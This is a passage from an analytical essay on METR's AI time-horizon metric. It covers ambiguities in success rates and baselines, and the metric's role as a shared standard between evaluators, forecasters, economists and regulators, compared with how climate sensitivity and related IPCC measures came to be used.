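One person could therefore say that this agent can handle two days' work, and another that it can handle ten minutes' work, even though they agree on every test result. The figures in the lower rows are only illustrations, because at high success rates a small error in the slope greatly changes the estimated time horizon.

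A 50% success rate on 16-hour tasks does not show whether an agent's failures repeat. The agent may have an even chance on every task, or it may always complete half of them and always fail the other half. If someone checks the result and allows a second attempt after a failure, success rises to 75% in the first case and stays at 50% in the second. Running the same tasks repeatedly can show which case holds. In METR's existing runs, the agent either passes every time or fails every time on most tasks, which is closer to the second case.

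The success curve can't show the difference because it averages over easy and hard tasks. Zhao points out that demographers have known about this kind of problem since the 1970s and that Ord mentioned it in a 2025 footnote.

Stating whether the hours are a newcomer's or an established employee's removes most of the conflict over whose hours count. How to convert between the two is an empirical question, and a better estimate would require newcomers and established employees at many organisations to do the same tasks.

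How hard the human baseliners try also matters, but more to an evaluator describing a model than to a forecaster. According to *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, better-motivated baseliners could shrink Claude Opus 4.5's human-relative horizon from 444 billion minutes to 36 minutes. The estimated date at which AI catches up with people would move only from early to late 2026.

The conflict over reference tasks is factual. METR and its critics agree that the suite consists mainly of software tasks, but disagree about how much can be inferred about other work from improvement on those tasks. The labour-market survey by Mertens and colleagues can't settle this because it tested only short written answers. To settle it, researchers could draw tasks from records of how people in many occupations spend their time, give agents the same files and software as the workers, time the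 workers, and have their managers judge the results. If agents' success rate fell about as steeply as it does on METR's tasks when tasks took humans longer, a time horizon would be meaningful for paid work in general, though its length would probably differ. If the success rate hardly fell, no correction factor would make the horizon meaningful for that work. For robots, Nguyen and Fithian suspect that human time may not be the best measure of a task.

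METR's graph gives every doubling of the time horizon the same height, but that doesn't establish that each doubling takes the same gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian propose checking how differently two agents perform on tasks at each other's horizons. If the horizons are 4 and 16 hours, then with GPT-5's slope the stronger agent would succeed on 76% of four-hour tasks, against the weaker one's 50%. With the slope from the labour-market survey, it would succeed on only 54%, so the fourfold difference in horizons would correspond to a very small difference in performance.

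An agent with a 16-hour horizon would reach 32 hours at its next doubling, beyond the 30 hours that TH1.1 covers. To tell whether that doubling is an ordinary step, evaluators would need many tasks of between 16 and perhaps 200 hours, with measured human times and results from both weak and strong agents. They could avoid the problem by publishing abstract ability scores, as Epoch AI does with its index, but readers would lose the familiar unit of time. Tying ability to something familiar predates METR's measure, and Nguyen and Fithian cite the Lexile Framework, which does this for reading.

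The last conflict is between what the best agent can do and what people get from the agents they use. It begins with two sources that measure different things and can both be accurate. METR tests public frontier models with a scaffold that suits them, while the OpenAI data that Naam contrasted with METR's chart describe the tasks researchers chose to delegate.

People disagree about why the use of agents lags behind. Employers may not yet have learned what to delegate, or agents may be unable to do most of the tasks that people still do themselves. An organisation could find out by recording every task that came up in a month, including those nobody delegated, and later giving a random sample to the best agent. If the agent completed many of the tasks that people had kept for themselves, the organisation had been slow to use it, and if it failed at most of them, staff had been right not to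 delegate them.

### A standard that others borrow

Four groups can use the time horizon in four ways, which gives it the flexibility of a boundary object, but a boundary object also needs two other components. Star (2010) names them in *Ceci n’est pas un objet-frontière !* and says many later authors neglected them. The object has to fit the groups' information needs and working arrangements, and people have to move back and forth between a loose common use and more tailored local ones. According to *The Boundaries of Boundary Objects*, a guide to Star's work, such objects arise when groups with different interests have to collaborate. Collins, Evans and Gorman (2017) warn in *Trading zones revisited* that people use the term loosely and should check that it explains something.

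Star and Griesemer credit the Berkeley museum's success partly to standardised methods and partly to boundary objects, which they treat as distinct. Grinnell set the methods, which gave collectors exact instructions for preserving, labelling and describing an animal. Amateurs with no knowledge of evolutionary theory could follow them on a camping trip. The boundary objects emerged as the groups worked together, without anyone designing them in this way, and each group had some control over them.

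By this test, the time horizon is closer to Grinnell's methods than to a boundary object. METR designed it, chooses the tasks and the baseliners, and decides when a new version replaces an old one. Forecasters, economists and policymakers have no formal say in these decisions. The baseliners contribute what Collins and colleagues call "deliverables". Their example is a contractor who installs a seismometer to specification without needing to know that it serves a gravitational-wave detector. METR also depends less on its users than Grinnell did. The collectors might have stopped sending animals if the museum's rules had spoiled their camping trips, whereas METR can measure a horizon without help from economists.

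This arrangement is normal in AI research. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) notes that people typically use benchmarks they did not help curate, and asks who has the power to establish them. The users listed in *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) are developers looking for errors, customers choosing a model, regulators judging whether a system is ready for use, researchers, and journalists reporting on the state of AI.

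METR's published data come closer to being a boundary object. Star and Griesemer describe one type, the repository, as an ordered collection, such as a library, from which people can borrow without having to agree on a purpose. METR puts its raw data and analysis code online, and people have used them for different purposes. Moss compared growth curves, Mertens and colleagues compared slopes with those in their own survey, and Tadepalli used the task lengths to estimate how AI research divides into long and short tasks.

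Some of this work has also passed both ways between METR and outside analysts. Nguyen and Fithian started from a curve that Alexander Barry had tried for METR, and Moss extended an analysis after hearing from Kwa. So the headline number, which is all that most policymakers and journalists see, is best described as a standard that METR sets and others borrow. The data behind it serve as a boundary object for people who can analyse them.

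The number is at least more robust than many shared terms, because everyone who cites METR's figure for a model refers to the same test, whatever premises they add. *How does HCI Understand Human Autonomy and Agency?* (2023), a study of research on human–computer interaction, gives "resilience" as an example of a term that failed to coordinate work on sustainability because different communities' understandings of it overlapped too little.

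Regulation could make the number's definition more rigid. Star observes, in a passage that Samuel Moore quotes, that administrators and regulators often try to control the movement between loose and strict uses and to make the two equivalent. A law that limited horizons to 100 hours would have to specify a task suite, a reference worker and a success rate, and companies would have to use that version even if it didn't suit them. Someone would first have to negotiate those choices. *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making* (2026) studies one setting for this, the regulatory sandbox, where companies try out AI systems under a regulator's supervision. It treats both the AI system and the regulation as boundary objects.

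### What the groups have coordinated without agreeing

Whether the horizon has created a trading zone depends on what the groups can now do together that they couldn't before. In Galison's example of the electron's mass, rival theorists agreed on what counted as evidence. When Walter Kaufmann's measurements went against Lorentz's theory, Lorentz wrote that he would have to abandon his hypothesis. Einstein doubted that Kaufmann had carried out the experiment properly, but he accepted that such an experiment mattered and designed a version he hoped someone would try.

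Evaluators and forecasters have a similar arrangement. Greenblatt and Kokotajlo disagree about when horizons will start growing faster than exponentially, but both treat METR's measurements as evidence. In early March, Cotra gave up a forecast for the end of 2026 after seeing one new result. People also carry knowledge between the two groups. Collins and colleagues call this "referred expertise" and give the example of astrophysicists who bring knowledge from their old field to a gravitational-wave project. Cotra, who forecast AI timelines at a grant-making foundation before moving to METR, seems to be another example.

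Evaluators and economists have coordinated much less. Lorentz and Einstein had each worked out what the electron experiments should show, but Acemoglu's estimate of AI's effect on productivity doesn't imply whether the next horizon will be 40 hours or 400, so an economist can accept either result without revising the estimate. Tadepalli's model does take the horizon's growth rate as an input, but uncertainty about that rate had almost no effect on its conclusion. So far evaluators and economists share a vocabulary and some data, but no test that could change the minds of both groups.

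The equivalent circuits of the wartime radar laboratory suggest that a simplified number is safe to share when it keeps what its users need. The circuits left out the fields around an irregular part of a microwave device but kept the voltages and currents that emerged far from it, which were what the engineers needed. Similarly, someone comparing two agents loses little by having only their horizons, but horizons leave out what happens during a task, which matters when deciding whether to split up a long job.

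Shared tools can connect research communities, just as shared measurements can. *Should attention be all we need?* (2022) applies both concepts to the transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. Researchers who use transformers in different fields can read one another's papers and borrow techniques without agreeing on much else.

### Climate sensitivity as a precedent

Scientists and governments have shared climate sensitivity as a measure for longer than time horizons have existed. It is how much the Earth's surface warms when carbon dioxide rises, usually when it doubles. *Boundary Objects*, Lahn's chapter about the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), recounts the measure's history, drawing on a 1998 study by van der Sluijs and colleagues, who called climate sensitivity an anchoring device.

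Modellers first used climate sensitivity to compare their models, by doubling the carbon dioxide in each one and seeing how much the temperature rose. The early assessment reports gave a range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C. In 1995, the IPCC's chair, Bert Bolin, presented this range to governments at the first UN climate conference in Berlin. By then the same range served as an estimate of how the real climate would behave, and policymakers' interest gave scientists a new reason to narrow it.

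*Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (2025) describes benchmarks as inherently built to compare systems, and Kwa and colleagues wanted the time horizon to be a scale that could compare GPT-2 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But in public debate, people now use the time horizon to answer how much work AI can do.

The shift is harder to justify for the horizon than it was for climate sensitivity. The Earth responds to carbon dioxide whether or not anyone builds a climate model, so modellers were all trying to estimate the same thing. An agent's horizon exists only relative to a set of tasks and the people who set the times for them. The change in what the climate range meant was easy to miss because the range itself stayed the same. By contrast, METR's horizons rise so quickly that readers tend to attribute every increase to better AI, including the extra hour or so that GPT-5 gained from the change of task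 suite.

Another of Lahn's examples is closer to METR's choice of a success rate. Global warming potentials convert emissions of other greenhouse gases into an equivalent amount of carbon dioxide. The result depends greatly on how many years of warming one counts, and the IPCC's first report offered three periods "as candidates for discussion". Governments soon treated the metric as an unambiguous fact, and used it to set emission limits and trade carbon credits. They could come to treat the 50% level the same way. METR publishes horizons at two success rates, and a regulator who wrote one of them into a rule would give legal force to a statistical convention.

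People can also stop accepting a shared number once they work out what they would have to do to meet it. In 2007, the IPCC published a table of the emission cuts that developed countries as a group would need to make to keep warming below 2 °C. Negotiators with different interests accepted it as a common reference, and it became known as the Bali Box. The scientists behind it later calculated what developing countries would also have to do. Critics attacked the numbers as unfair, and the table stopped serving as common ground. AI companies are already having a similar argument about OpenAI's proposed limits on pretraining loss, which Kaplan thinks would push developers towards reinforcement learning. Companies would probably raise the same kind of objection to a limit on time horizons as soon as they calculated which of them it would stop first.

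### Whether the number hides disagreement

In *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem*, Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone (2026) call something a "counterfeit boundary object" when groups share it and each wrongly believes that the others understand it the same way. With a genuine boundary object, the groups know that their readings differ. The paper's examples are psychological words such as "learning" and "trust" in rules for AI agents, and its argument is conceptual rather than based on a study of how people use the words.

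The same time horizon figure can be a shared reference among specialists but only appear to be one in a headline. A newsletter reader who learned that Claude Opus 4.5 could "reliably" do five-hour tasks had no way of knowing that METR's figure was for a 50% success rate. Specialists are less likely to be misled, because METR publishes the measure's limitations and the better forecasts state which success rate and target they use.

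Expert agreement on a number can cause a different problem. In 2010, van der Sluijs and co-authors argued that the IPCC, in seeking consensus, had given too little attention to scientific and political dissent, and that this had hindered a full political debate about climate in the Netherlands. Something similar could happen with AI. Two people who agree that horizons will reach 200 hours in 2027 may still disagree about whether anyone should be allowed to build a system with that horizon, and a debate about doubling times can easily draw attention away from that question.

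In the measure's defence, a number can reveal disagreements that vaguer language would hide. Cotra's prediction of 24 hours was specific enough to be shown too cautious in March, whereas a prediction of "much longer tasks by the end of the year" would not have been. The dispute over Moss's 80% horizons led to the question of how accurate experts' time estimates are, which someone could measure. Mertens and colleagues could compare METR's tests directly with their own survey because both used human time.

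This defence works only if rival views predict different results that someone will be able to check. Moss's *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* gives dates for a horizon of 125 years of human work. The 95% interval runs from June 2031 to October 2033 if growth is exponential, and from July 2028 to March 2032 on one of the faster curves. Any date from June 2031 to March 2032 would fit both, and nobody can time a baseliner on a 125-year task. The one-month horizon is a more practical test. If agents reached it in 2027, that would fall outside Moss's interval for exponential growth, but the summer of 2028 would fit either curve.
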